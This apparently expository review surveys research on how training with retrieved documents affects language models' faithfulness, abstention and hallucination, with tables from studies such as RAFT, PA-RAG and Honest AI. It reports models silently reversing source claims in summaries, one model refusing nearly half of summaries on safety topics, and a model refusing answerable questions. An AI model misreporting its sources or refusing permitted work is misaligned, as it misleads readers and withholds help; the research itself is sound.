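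Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, studied the effect of wording more closely by expressing 3,462 false claims in 19 ways each and testing models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. A model counted as following a claim only if it affirmed the false answer and denied the true one in separate yes-or-no questions. Instruction-tuned models generally followed the claims less often than pretrained ones, although the tuned version of Qwen3-8B agreed 18.1% more than the pretrained version. Larger Llama and Gemma models also generally followed the claims less often than smaller ones.

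Some of the effects of wording look like good judgment. An appeal to an authority persuaded models more easily than a report of what someone's brother believes. But phrasing a claim as if to a child, as in "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London", also made it more persuasive, even though the phrasing gives no extra reason to believe the claim.

Both studies used only false claims, so a model that weighs evidence well and one that repeats its memory regardless of the evidence would both score well. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to include passages that correct outdated facts, such as a handbook page with a new carry-over allowance.

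Whether a model should follow the context or its memory also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) concludes that always following the context and always trusting memory can both do harm. Finishing a quote with "heavy" doesn't require believing anything false, so answering "fonder" is a failure to follow an instruction. So is answering from memory after being told to use only the context. Not everything that Goyal and colleagues observed can therefore be defended as good judgment.

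A summary should report what its source says, whether or not it is true. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differ only in whether the main claim agrees with what models believe. They asked models to summarize both versions and compared how often the summaries were faithful. A summary with a separate, explicit disclaimer still counted as faithful, so a model could report a false claim without endorsing it.

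After supervised fine-tuning, models were 4.2 to 12.3 percentage points less faithful to the claims they disagreed with. The gap was larger after DPO, reaching 31.2 points for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3. On documents about safety and social bias, the share of that model's summaries that silently reversed the source's claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely did this (1.3%), but openly refused to summarize 46.6% of such documents. A refusal may be unhelpful, but the reader knows the summary is missing, whereas a silently reversed summary gives the reader a false belief about the source, however good the model's reasons for disagreeing with it.

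DPO made Tulu 3 less faithful to its sources, but it made the models in Gupta and Gupta's experiments follow their passages more often, so the method does not determine whether a model follows its sources more or less. Gupta and Gupta's preference pairs rewarded following the passage, while Zahraei and colleagues suggest that ordinary preference data penalizes repeating a harmful or false claim.

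### How training can raise or lower reliance

The fall in reliance conflicts less with the earlier results than it seems. Lee and colleagues compared two finished models, one tuned with passages and one without, and tests run only at the end of training would miss the fall. Goyal and colleagues tested one model at different points during training. Llama 2 finished its run on TULU at about 35%, a little above the 30% where it started. A copy trained with passages could therefore follow documents much less than it did at its peak, but still more than a copy trained without them.

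The studies also differed in how much new information the context added. Every item in Park and colleagues' news experiment was invented, so no model could know it in advance. Uzunoglu and colleagues used hard exam questions, on which documents raised the accuracy of even their largest untuned model by about 22 points, so the documents often supplied something the model lacked. An instruction dataset full of facts about famous people and capital cities supplies much less. Whether a passage adds anything depends on the model as well as the question, and a page that is redundant for a large model can be necessary for a small one.

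If this is right, training with relevant documents should raise reliance less in larger models, which already know more. In the experiment by Uzunoglu and colleagues, relevant documents did raise reliance most in the smallest model and least in the largest, compared with training on irrelevant documents. But compared with the untuned models, the increase shows no steady trend with size.

A more direct test would sort the training questions by whether the model can already answer them closed-book, then tune one copy on the questions it knows and another on those it does not, with a document beside each question. The filter on Alpaca and SQuAD comes close, but it removed only a quarter of the examples. The tests that followed covered knowledge conflicts and standard benchmarks, which do not show whether a model invents an answer when it has neither the document nor the fact. A model trained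 mostly on redundant context gets a lot of practice answering from memory, which works for questions about public holidays. If it does the same when asked about carry-over, a rule it never learned, it will make up a number.

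## Documents that lack the answer

When a passage repeats what a model already knows, training rewards answers from memory. It does so more strongly when the passage lacks the answer but the training example requires one anyway. Suppose the search tool had returned the page on sick leave for some of the carry-over questions in the company's training data. The company would have to choose between keeping "five" as the target and training the model to say that the page does not cover carry-over.

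These targets push the same scores in opposite directions. Suppose that with the sick-leave page in context, the model gives the same probabilities as it did earlier on the bare question, 0.01 for "five" and 0.30 for the first word of "I don't know". Training on "five" again raises the score of "five" and lowers that of the refusal. If the target is the refusal instead, its score rises with a gradient of 0.70 and the score of "five" barely changes. Researchers have tried both targets, some to help models recall facts when search fails and others to get models to admit the failure.

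### Answering without the right document

In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) gave an early recipe for training a model to answer even when the documents lack the answer, and compared it to studying for an open-book exam. They built their training data for Llama 2 7B in four steps.

1. Pair each question with the document that answers it and four distractors, which are documents that do not.
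2. Have GPT-4 write a target that reasons step by step, quotes the useful document and gives the answer.
3. Keep the useful document in a share P of the examples and leave only distractors in the rest.
4. Fine-tune on all the examples.

The third step is meant to force the model to memorize answers. As written, the recipe uses the same target whether or not the useful document is included. The paper's example target quotes a sentence saying that a hotel company has its head office in Delhi. If the document is removed and the target is unchanged, the model learns to quote text it cannot see. The paper does not test whether the trained models invent quotations.

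The table compares RAFT with a copy of the model tuned on questions and answers alone. The last three tests require correct calls to software libraries.

| Test | Tuned without documents, tested without | Tuned without documents, tested with | RAFT, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 59.7 | 71.6 | 73.3 |
| HotpotQA | 6.4 | 4.4 | 35.3 |
| HuggingFace | 61.1 | 42.6 | 74.0 |
| Torch Hub | 84.9 | 82.8 | 85.0 |
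| TensorFlow Hub | 86.6 | 60.3 | 86.9 |

The copy tuned without documents scored lower on four of the five tests when it was given documents. RAFT avoided that loss, but on Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub it did no better with documents than the other copy did without them. A good part of RAFT's lead also comes from the written-out reasoning. Without that reasoning, RAFT's score fell by 9.7 points on HotpotQA and by 14.9 on HuggingFace, where it dropped below the other copy's score without documents.

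Zhang and colleagues also varied P on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The best value ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the dataset, so removing the useful document from some training examples did not always help. The test prompts always included the useful document, along with four distractors. The experiment therefore measured how well the model reads. It did not test whether the model can recall an answer when retrieval fails, which was the reason for removing documents.

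### Each question with and without its document

RAFT permanently pairs each training question with either passages that include the answer or passages that lack it. A model may therefore memorize the answers missing from its passages and learn to look up the others. Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) call this conditional memorization bias in *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*. Their method, PA-RAG, gives each training question an average of 4.6 differently worded answers and randomly pairs each answer with one of the two kinds of passages, so most questions appear with both.

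The researchers trained Mistral 7B on two technical manuals that IBM published in 2024, after the model's training data ended. A larger model wrote about 5,100 questions and answers on the first manual and 33,600 on the second, and the researchers split both sets into training and test data. At test time, a search tool supplied five passages from a collection of 34 IBM publications.

The clearest evidence for the bias comes from a training run that split the first manual by chapter. Questions on chapters 1 to 3 always came with useless passages, and questions on chapters 4 and 5 always came with useful ones. The table compares this run with PA-RAG's random mix on recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer.

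| Chapters | Passages in the sorted run | Search failed, sorted to mixed | Search succeeded, sorted to mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Always useless | 71.3 to 70.9 | 76.0 to 79.9 |
| 4 and 5 | Always useful | 68.1 to 75.0 | 79.1 to 80.5 |

Always including the right passage in training lowered scores by 6.9 points when search later failed, while never including it lowered them by 3.9 points when search later succeeded. Both effects appeared within a single model, so differences in the amount of training or in general familiarity with documents cannot explain them. This is good evidence that a model can learn to depend on context for one part of a body of knowledge but not another.

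The effect is much milder than the contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues found with invented news. Before any training, Mistral's recall was 57.7 on the questions about this manual for which search failed. After training with the passage always provided, its recall was 68.1 on chapters 4 and 5. This suggests that the model still learned something, although some of the gain could come from matching the style of the reference answers.

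Two other models, Mixtral and Llama 3.3, also judged whether each answer conveyed the same message as the reference. The table gives the percentage of answers each model accepted when search failed, with Mixtral's figure first. The fifth row is for a version of RAFT that shows every question in both conditions, but with only one wording of the answer.

| Model | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|
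| Untuned, with passages | 61.1 / 56.4 | 58.6 / 58.9 |
| Tuned without passages, tested without | 83.8 / 81.9 | 69.4 / 70.7 |
| Tuned without passages, tested with | 71.9 / 79.5 | 61.7 / 61.9 |
| RAFT | 76.0 / 78.4 | 73.1 / 75.1 |
| RAFT with both conditions | 80.2 / 78.3 | 77.0 / 74.8 |
| PA-RAG | 91.0 / 89.8 | 83.7 / 82.8 |

Bhushan and colleagues argue that the improvement from the fourth row to the fifth confirms the bias. The gain is about four points on each manual when Mixtral judges the answers, but there is none when Llama does, so the chapter test is better evidence of the bias. Most of PA-RAG's advantage comes from the varied wording. With only one answer per question, its score on the first manual, as judged by Llama, fell from 89.8 to 78.9, about level with RAFT.

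PA-RAG improved recall without making the model worse at reading retrieved documents. When search succeeded on the first manual, Llama accepted 96.1% of PA-RAG's answers, compared with 94.1% for the untuned model and 87.6% for RAFT. PA-RAG's training also includes general tasks, with the model's own earlier answers as targets. Its average on four general benchmarks fell by 1.2 points, while RAFT's fell by 5.4.

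In this study, a search failed if none of the five passages came from the document the question was based on. The untuned model, which had never seen the manuals, still answered more than half of these questions acceptably, so passages from other documents must often have contained the answer, or general knowledge was enough. Performance after a failed search therefore doesn't reliably show how a model behaves without the answer.

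Neither RAFT nor PA-RAG includes a training example in which the right response is to abstain, and neither paper counts abstentions. This may do little harm for facts that the training questions cover. But the questions for the two manuals covered only 84.4% and 82.5% of the text, and the same training could lead the model to answer questions about the rest without support. If the company trains its assistant this way and never includes a question about parental leave, the input after a failed search on parental leave will look just like the training examples in which the assistant had to give a definite answer.

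### How documents affect abstention

The opposite recipe responds to a problem that Joren and colleagues measured in 2024 models, which abstained less often when given documents. Adding documents cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6% (the drop described earlier), and GPT-4o's only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%.

The paper does not specify which questions these rates cover. Gemini's 100% matches its closed-book result on FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. But the rates with documents can't cover all of FreshQA, because elsewhere in the paper Claude answered about 64% of those questions correctly with documents, and 64% and 52% add up to more than 100%. The rates would fit if they covered only the 100 or so FreshQA questions whose documents were insufficient. In that case, Gemini, which answered 41.2% of that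 group correctly, would have answered about 40% incorrectly. Without documents, it answered no FreshQA questions, so it got none wrong.

In a smaller test, people labelled the documents for 115 hard questions as sufficient or insufficient. When the documents were insufficient, the five models abstained on 50% to 73% of the questions and answered between 15% (GPT-4o) and 40% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) incorrectly. The paper gives no closed-book scores for this set, so it does not show how many of those errors the documents caused.

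Abstaining whenever the documents are insufficient would also throw away correct answers. On the larger benchmarks, the strongest models were right 35% to 62% of the time in such cases. Some questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer, can be guessed. For others, the answer is already in the model's memory, or the document supplies one step of the reasoning and the model's memory supplies the next. Joren and colleagues therefore left the model's weights unchanged and added a filter that withholds answers likely to be wrong, based on the model's own confidence and a label for whether the documents are sufficient. Among the answers still given, the share that were correct rose by 2% to 10%.

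### Training the model to say "I don't know"

Joren and colleagues also tried to teach abstention directly, by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with documents. One version kept all the real answers as targets. Another replaced a random 20% of them with "I don't know". A third also replaced 20%, all from questions whose documents were insufficient. The table gives the percentages of correct, wrong and abstaining responses. Musique, like HotpotQA, requires combining several facts.

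| Model | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned, no documents | 6.6 / 63.6 / 29.8 | 32.0 / 60.4 / 7.6 |
| Untuned, with documents | 28.8 / 59.4 / 11.8 | 46.6 / 44.2 / 9.2 |
| Tuned on real answers | 31.4 / 68.6 / 0 | 43.4 / 56.6 / 0 |
| "I don't know" for a random 20% | 23.0 / 75.8 / 1.2 | 41.6 / 57.6 / 0.8 |
| "I don't know" for 20%, all insufficient | 23.0 / 74.8 / 2.2 | 41.2 / 56.8 / 2.0 |

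Tuning on real answers eliminated abstention, and errors rose by 9.2 points on Musique and 12.4 on HotpotQA. Unlike most of the experiments described so far, this one measures honesty after context-augmented training, and the result is bad. But it does not settle the question for documents that contain the answer, because only 44% of the HotpotQA questions from which the researchers drew their training set had sufficient documents. More than half of the training examples therefore trained the model to give an answer that the input did not support, and the gradient pushes hardest against "I don't know" in those examples. Training one copy of the model on sufficient documents alone would show whether the documents or the missing answers caused the decline in honesty.

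The refusals in the training data had surprisingly little effect, perhaps because there were so few. If 56% of the 2,000 HotpotQA examples had insufficient documents, that makes about 1,120, and the third version changed the target to a refusal in only 400 of them. The other 720 or so still trained the model to answer, so more of the examples with insufficient documents taught answering than refusing. The researchers also kept the checkpoint that gave the most correct answers, which favors models that rarely abstain, and they report that results varied a lot between checkpoints.

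The opposite problem appears when the training data contains far more refusals. In *Honest AI*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for a competition that scored a perfect answer 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer -1. They kept the real target for comparison questions, questions with a false premise and those whose answer was yes, no, true or false, and replaced every other target with "I don't know". They reasoned that this would teach the model to separate easy questions from hard ones.

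The model answered 15.2% of 323 competition questions correctly and 5.6% incorrectly, and gave no answer to 79.3%. About 73% of the answers it gave were correct, and it won the competition's category for questions with a false premise. But it also replied "I don't know" when asked for a 2010 film directed by Christopher Nolan. The choice of which targets to replace depended on neither the documents nor the model's knowledge, so these targets could not have taught the model to recognize that an answer was missing. It probably learned which types of question to refuse.

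On 300 practice questions, sending those about film to another model with search results raised the total score slightly, from 0.073 to 0.086. The share without an answer fell from 85.3% to 81.3%, while correct answers rose from 11.0% to 13.6% and wrong ones from 3.7% to 5.0%. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the refused questions the original Llama 2 could have answered, so the number of needless refusals is unknown, but the Nolan question is probably not the only one.

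Trust-Align, the method in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024), aims to teach models to cite their documents and to refuse. It uses DPO, which the paper compares with supervised fine-tuning. In principle, preference training suits this problem because it can use pairs of responses to penalize unsupported answers in some examples and needless refusals in others.

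### Ignoring a false document

A model can also learn to ignore a misleading document when a good one is available. In *Finetune-RAG*, Lee, Lin and Tan (2025) built 1,653 examples from legal texts, scientific papers, books and web pages. Each has a question, a passage with the right answer, a made-up misleading passage, and a target answer based only on the right passage. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 20 steps and had GPT-4o grade the answers to the test questions.

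Accuracy rose from 77.0% to 98.2%, or about 35 more correct answers on roughly 165 test questions. Ratings for helpfulness and depth also improved by the end of training. In a variant that marked the passages with XML tags, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 52.7% after two steps, then rose to 97.0% by the end.

The gain shows that a model can learn to choose between passages, but it may not have learned to judge whether they are true. The training and test passages came from the same process, so the model could have learned to recognize some trait of the made-up ones, such as their style. Lee, Lin and Tan did not test the model with the made-up passage alone. Every example contained a passage with the right answer, so the model got no practice in abstaining. If it learned to always pick the better of two passages, it would answer incorrectly when both are wrong.

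### Removing one necessary clue

Newer models also tend to keep answering when their input lacks something they need. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives a few phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, then asks for new translations, and is meant to be solvable from that information alone. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third example contains *hoti*, the word for "is", and two questions require it.

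The researchers define an example's Question Damage Score as the number of questions that involve a word that appears in no other example. Deleting Pali example 3 damages two questions, so its score is 2. In 46 of the puzzles, at least one example has a score above zero. The researchers made one version of each puzzle without its highest-scoring example and another without a random example, 106 versions in all. They told GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to use only the puzzle and to write "N/A" for any question they could not solve.

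| Model | Altered puzzles with no answer | Of these, answered before the deletion | Exact matches, original to highest-scoring example deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 43.3% to 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 21 | 39.7% to 31.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 2 | 74.7% to 70.4% |

The last column covers only puzzles that the model attempted. The counts of unanswered puzzles include empty outputs. Claude's 21 unanswered puzzles were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, which suggests that it was not responding to the missing word.

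These counts probably make the models look worse than they were. A deletion usually makes only some of a puzzle's questions unanswerable, so the right response is to mark those "N/A" and answer the rest. The paper counts unanswered puzzles, not unanswered questions, so a model that did this might not show up in the count. Exact matches fell only slightly because most questions in an altered puzzle still had all the clues they needed.

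The models also gave correct answers that the remaining examples did not seem to support. Gemini, acting as a judge, labeled 33 of the 46 versions missing a necessary example as unsolvable. Yet in 21 of the 53 puzzles, it scored at least as well on a version it had labeled unsolvable as on the original. In seven of those, it scored higher, and on one Cherokee puzzle its score rose from 70% to 90%. Each version was run only once, so some of those gains could be due to chance.

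A correct answer after a deletion may reflect real knowledge. The puzzles include Welsh, Turkish and Swedish, which a large model partly knows, and the solutions are public. The score also treats each written word as a unit, so a solver may be able to rebuild a missing word from parts that appear elsewhere. In such cases the model has broken the instruction to use only the puzzle, but it hasn't confabulated.

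The results with every example removed are a better sign of guessing. The models had explicit permission to decline, but Gemini answered all 53 puzzles and matched the official answers 27.0% of the time. Claude left 4 puzzles unanswered and matched 15.1%, and GPT left 10 unanswered and matched 17.3%. Exact matching is a strict standard for translations, but most of these answers were wrong.

### True documents about something else

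Search tools often return a page that is accurate and on topic but answers a slightly different question. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 959 multiple-choice questions. Each question has five options, including "insufficient information", and comes with three short contexts. For a question about California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, the contexts would be as follows.

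| Context | Content | True? | About the right date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | The 2015 wage, given for 2015 | Yes | Yes |
| Out of scope | The 2016 wage, given for 2016 | Yes | No |
| False | The 2016 wage, given for 2015 | No | Yes |

The out-of-scope and false contexts point to the same wrong option, called the lure. Other questions change the place or the person instead of the date. The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, without extended reasoning. They analyzed only the questions each model had answered correctly without context, so that any later error would come from the context.

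With only the out-of-scope context, the six models stayed with the right answer 56.8% of the time, switched to the lure 29.3% and abstained 12.2%. OLMo 2 raised the lure average by choosing it on 72.8% of its questions, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. With only the false context, the six models chose the lure 75.4% of the time.

Some of the initially correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which are easier to overturn. On a sample of 200 questions, the researchers required a correct answer under three different orderings of the options, and about 62% of the initially correct answers passed. The out-of-scope context still led to the lure on 18.4% of these, compared with 27.7% of the unfiltered sample, so even solid knowledge gave only partial protection.

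Adding the gold context nearly eliminated the effect of the out-of-scope context, and the models chose the lure in only 0.9% of cases. The false context still misled them in 21.0% of cases, though this depended heavily on order. The rate was 3.9% when the gold context came first and 38.1% when the false one did.

When asked separately whether the out-of-scope context applied to the question, the models correctly answered no 62.4% of the time. Even on the questions where a model answered no, it chose the lure 20.3% of the time when it had to answer the question itself, so failure to detect the mismatch explains only some of the errors. Checking whether a document applies and answering from it seem to be partly separate skills, so training one may not improve the other.

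Wang, Chu and colleagues also instructed the models to answer only from context that applies, without outside knowledge, and to abstain otherwise. With the out-of-scope context, lure choices fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9%, and correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. The models were abstaining as instructed, but they had answered all of these questions correctly without any context. The instruction eliminated three or four correct answers for each error it prevented. Even with only the gold context, it lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3%.

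### Whether abstention carries over

None of these studies tests whether a model that learns to abstain when given documents also abstains without them, or the reverse. Such a test would give the most direct evidence on whether training with context can make a model more honest when the context is missing. Joren and colleagues come close, but they tested their tuned models only with documents. R-Tuning, a method that Lee, Lin and Tan describe, is designed for use without documents. It finds questions that a model answers wrongly from memory and adds a statement such as "I am unsure" to the training answers.

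Either result is plausible. A model could learn to abstain by estimating how likely its answer is to be right, which should help with or without documents. Or it could learn to compare the question with the supplied text and decline when they don't match. Without any text, it can't make that comparison, and it may handle the question as it did before this training.

Whether existing models abstain seems to depend heavily on the form of the input. In the study by Chandradevan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B abstained far more often after a message that search had found nothing than after irrelevant passages. In the table above, untuned Mistral abstained more often without documents on Musique but slightly less often on HotpotQA. A model that combined all its information into one estimate of its own reliability would probably be more consistent. But neither study trained a model to abstain in one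 condition and then tested it in the other.

Such an experiment would need three copies of a model. One would learn to decline questions whose documents lack the answer, another would learn to decline questions that come without documents and that it cannot answer from memory, and a third would train on the same questions without any refusals. Researchers would then test each copy on both kinds of question, including many that it could answer before training. Those answerable questions would help distinguish an honest copy from one that had learned to refuse almost everything, as the model in *Honest AI* did.

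## Training on answers that use facts the model cannot see

When RAFT removes the useful document from a training example, the target answer still quotes it. The same problem arises whenever a target answer depends on text the model isn't given, such as a handbook page that a company's staff read but left out of the training data.

### Why imitation might teach guessing

John Schulman, who led the development of ChatGPT, argued in a public lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023, that training models on answers that use facts they cannot see teaches them to make things up. Berkeley News released the lecture as a podcast episode, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported his view that the problem also arises when another model writes the training answers. A small model that imitates ChatGPT's output copies answers that use facts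 it may not have learned.

Goldberg (2023) explains the reasoning in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Developers train a model on questions and correct answers without knowing which answers it has already learned. If it has learned an answer, training teaches it to use its memory, as intended. If it hasn't, training still makes that answer more probable. The model may then memorize that one pair, which does little harm or good. Or it may generalize, as developers hope it will from fine-tuning, and the general habit that fits such examples is to give a plausible answer without having learned the fact.

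Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had made a similar argument two years earlier, with a short formula. If h stands for the facts that the human author could see and the model cannot, then a model that imitates the author perfectly gives each answer the probability

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | h) · P(h)

where the sum covers every possible value of h. This is the same as guessing h and then answering as if the guess were an observation. Suppose a model trains on leave questions from many companies, half of which allow five days, 30% ten and 20% none. Every author had the handbook open, so every answer is short and definite. A perfect imitator would say "five" half the time, "ten" 30% of the time and "none" 20% of the time. These probabilities match the facts, so in one sense the model is well calibrated. But it never says that it is unsure, because no author ever did.

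Goldberg limits the argument to questions a model must answer from memory, and thinks imitation works for tasks that come with a text to work from. This agrees with the earlier gradient arithmetic, in which the handbook page removed most of the pressure against "I don't know". Gao also says that supplying the missing information would solve the problem in theory, but warns that this "fails silently" if the developers forget one relevant fact, because the model guesses it and gives no sign of guessing.

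Both authors see reinforcement learning as a better fit, because it scores the model's own answers and can penalize wrong guesses. One reader of Goldberg's essay objected that fine-tuning can change the weights that store facts, so a model trained on "five" may learn that the answer is five, as it would in pretraining. Another objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, models trained only by imitation hallucinated less than models that were then also trained with reinforcement learning. A third reader replied that this advantage appeared only in the largest model.

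### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first checked which facts Google's PaLM 2-S already knew by asking each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's top answer and 16 random samples, then used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four groups.

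| Group | Top answers | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on closed-book questions, keeping the training set the same size and varying the share of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

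The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After 5 to 10 passes over the data, when accuracy on new questions peaked, it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and accuracy had fallen. A simple equation fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

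Both shares are fractions of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown and the model eventually learns all of it, the equation predicts a loss of about 4.2 points. In the experiment with that mix, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Training on unknown facts alone lowered accuracy more. On highly known facts, it fell from a peak of 95.6% to 55.8% after 50 passes. A weaker form of the effect also appeared on kinds of questions absent from the training set, so learning where unfamiliar places are could cause errors about who founded a company.

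In the experiment with half known and half unknown facts, the model answered every test question, so any drop in accuracy meant an equal rise in wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". They report the share of test questions the model answered and its accuracy on those, from which readers can calculate the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" responses.

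| Targets for unknown facts | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | Stopped at the peak | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Real answers | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped at the peak | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the peak, the new targets removed about five wrong answers for every correct answer lost. Joren and colleagues got a far worse result using a smaller share of refusals, which they did not match to the questions the model could not answer. Here, half the targets were refusals, and they were matched to those questions. A developer could prepare such data for any model, but would need to sort the questions again each time because different models can answer different ones.

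### Forgetting or guessing

Schulman's argument predicts errors of this kind, but they could have another cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. Accuracy stayed level when the training set contained only known facts.

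A test of the explanation used invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". No model could know the country in either case, so if training to answer without knowledge caused the errors, both sets should have caused them. Training on a million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on places with codes lowered it by at most 4.

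The effect also grew as the names became more like real ones. With 10,000 places, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for pure codes, by 3.8 and 7.2 for two mixtures of codes and names, and by 10.3 for realistic names. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference. The model represents similar names in similar ways, so teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also moves its answer for Milan toward Greece. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also finds that similarity affects how severe the errors are, and that a small amount of known material at the end of training reduces them.

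This is good evidence about why models lose facts, but Schulman was mainly concerned with questions that a model could never answer. Kaplan and colleagues count an error only if the model answered the question correctly before training. One of their models would have been ideal for testing Schulman's concern. When they trained only its attention layers, it learned just 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on known ones, so throughout training its targets were answers that it did not know and could not store. The paper does not report whether this model became more willing to guess about unfamiliar places.

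Other work supports Schulman on this point. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in its training data. If those were definite answers, the model gives definite answers too. Gekhman and colleagues also cite an experiment that closely resembles the company's case. Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model on answers that a pretrained model had written from memory and another on answers written with the help of retrieved documents. The second model was less factual, although its training answers had better support.

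### Supplying the facts through removable weights

If the harm comes from facts the model lacks, a developer could supply those facts during training and remove them afterwards. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, did this with weights instead of documents. Their method adds two sets of LoRA weights to a pretrained Llama 3 8B model.

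1. Break each training answer into short factual statements, and paraphrase each one several times.
2. Train the first set of weights, the knowledge LoRA, on these statements.
3. Freeze it, then train a second set, the skill LoRA, to do the actual task with the knowledge LoRA in place.
4. Remove the knowledge LoRA and use the original model with the skill LoRA alone.

In the third step, the model already has every fact in the target answer. The skill LoRA therefore doesn't need to store those facts, and it isn't trained to state facts that the model lacks.

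For biographies, the researchers invented people and made several versions of the facts about each one. In one version, the knowledge LoRA might hold only Avery Linwood's birth year, and the target biography would give only that year. In another, it would hold only the birthplace. The request is the same both times, so the skill LoRA can succeed only by using the facts the rest of the model currently holds.

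The trained models then wrote about real people and real medical topics, and answered short questions. The score for the two writing tasks is the percentage of specific claims that Wikipedia supports.

| Training | Biographies | Claims per biography | Medical topics | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, real data | 32.7 | 20.8 | 69.9 | 46.4 |
| Ordinary, familiar subjects only | 41.2 | 15.4 | 65.9 | 45.3 |
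| Invented data, no knowledge stage | 15.4 | 20.6 | 64.4 | 45.0 |
| Prerequisite learning | 45.3 | 16.0 | 74.4 | 47.9 |

Training on invented biographies without the knowledge stage produced a score less than half that of ordinary fine-tuning, as expected from the imitation argument. With the knowledge stage, the same biographies produced the best score. This comparison may overstate the value of the knowledge stage, because without it the training data pairs the same request with different answers and gives no indication of which is wanted. The 12.6-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning on real data is a safer measure.

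Multiplying the scores by the number of claims suggests that the ordinary model made roughly 7 supported and 14 unsupported claims per biography, while the model trained with prerequisite learning made roughly 7 and 9. The training seems to have reduced invention without adding knowledge. Because shorter biographies tend to be more accurate whatever the method, Liu and colleagues also compared models trained to write at various lengths, and theirs was the most accurate at every length. On short questions, where every model has to give an answer, the gain was only 1.5 points.

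Two more tests show that the skill LoRA learned to draw on the model's knowledge without storing facts itself. In the first, the researchers made two new knowledge LoRAs about invented people who were not in the skill LoRA's training data. One encoded that Mira Telka was an astrophysicist, and the other that she was an architect. With either in place, the model gave the matching answer about 95% of the time. In the second test, the researchers removed the knowledge LoRA and asked the model about the invented facts in the training data. It answered 4.0% correctly, about the same as a model never trained on those facts, while a model trained on them directly answered 58.0% correctly. Supplying the facts through weights prevented storage about as completely as the contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues found with news items.

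This is the closest existing test of whether supplying facts in training makes a model more truthful once they are gone, and the model did become more truthful. However, the result may not carry over to documents. When the facts are in the weights, the input looks the same during training and afterwards, so the model can only do well in training by recalling what it knows. If the facts are in a handbook page, the model can instead learn to copy from the page, which doesn't help when the page is missing. Liu and colleagues did not train a comparison model with the same facts in its input, and they started from a pretrained model that had no habit of declining questions.

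They did test abstention in an extension of the method. For some of the invented facts, they skipped the knowledge stage and trained the model to answer "I don't know", then compared the result with ordinary refusal training.

| Test questions | Response | Ordinary refusal training | Prerequisite learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Correct | 53.2% | 54.9% |
| Model knows the answer | Abstained | 35.5% | 33.6% |
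| Model does not know | Abstained | 85.3% | 85.6% |

The differences are tiny, and both models declined about a third of the questions they could have answered. The method's main benefit is therefore fewer unsupported claims in long answers.

### A teacher that sees the solution

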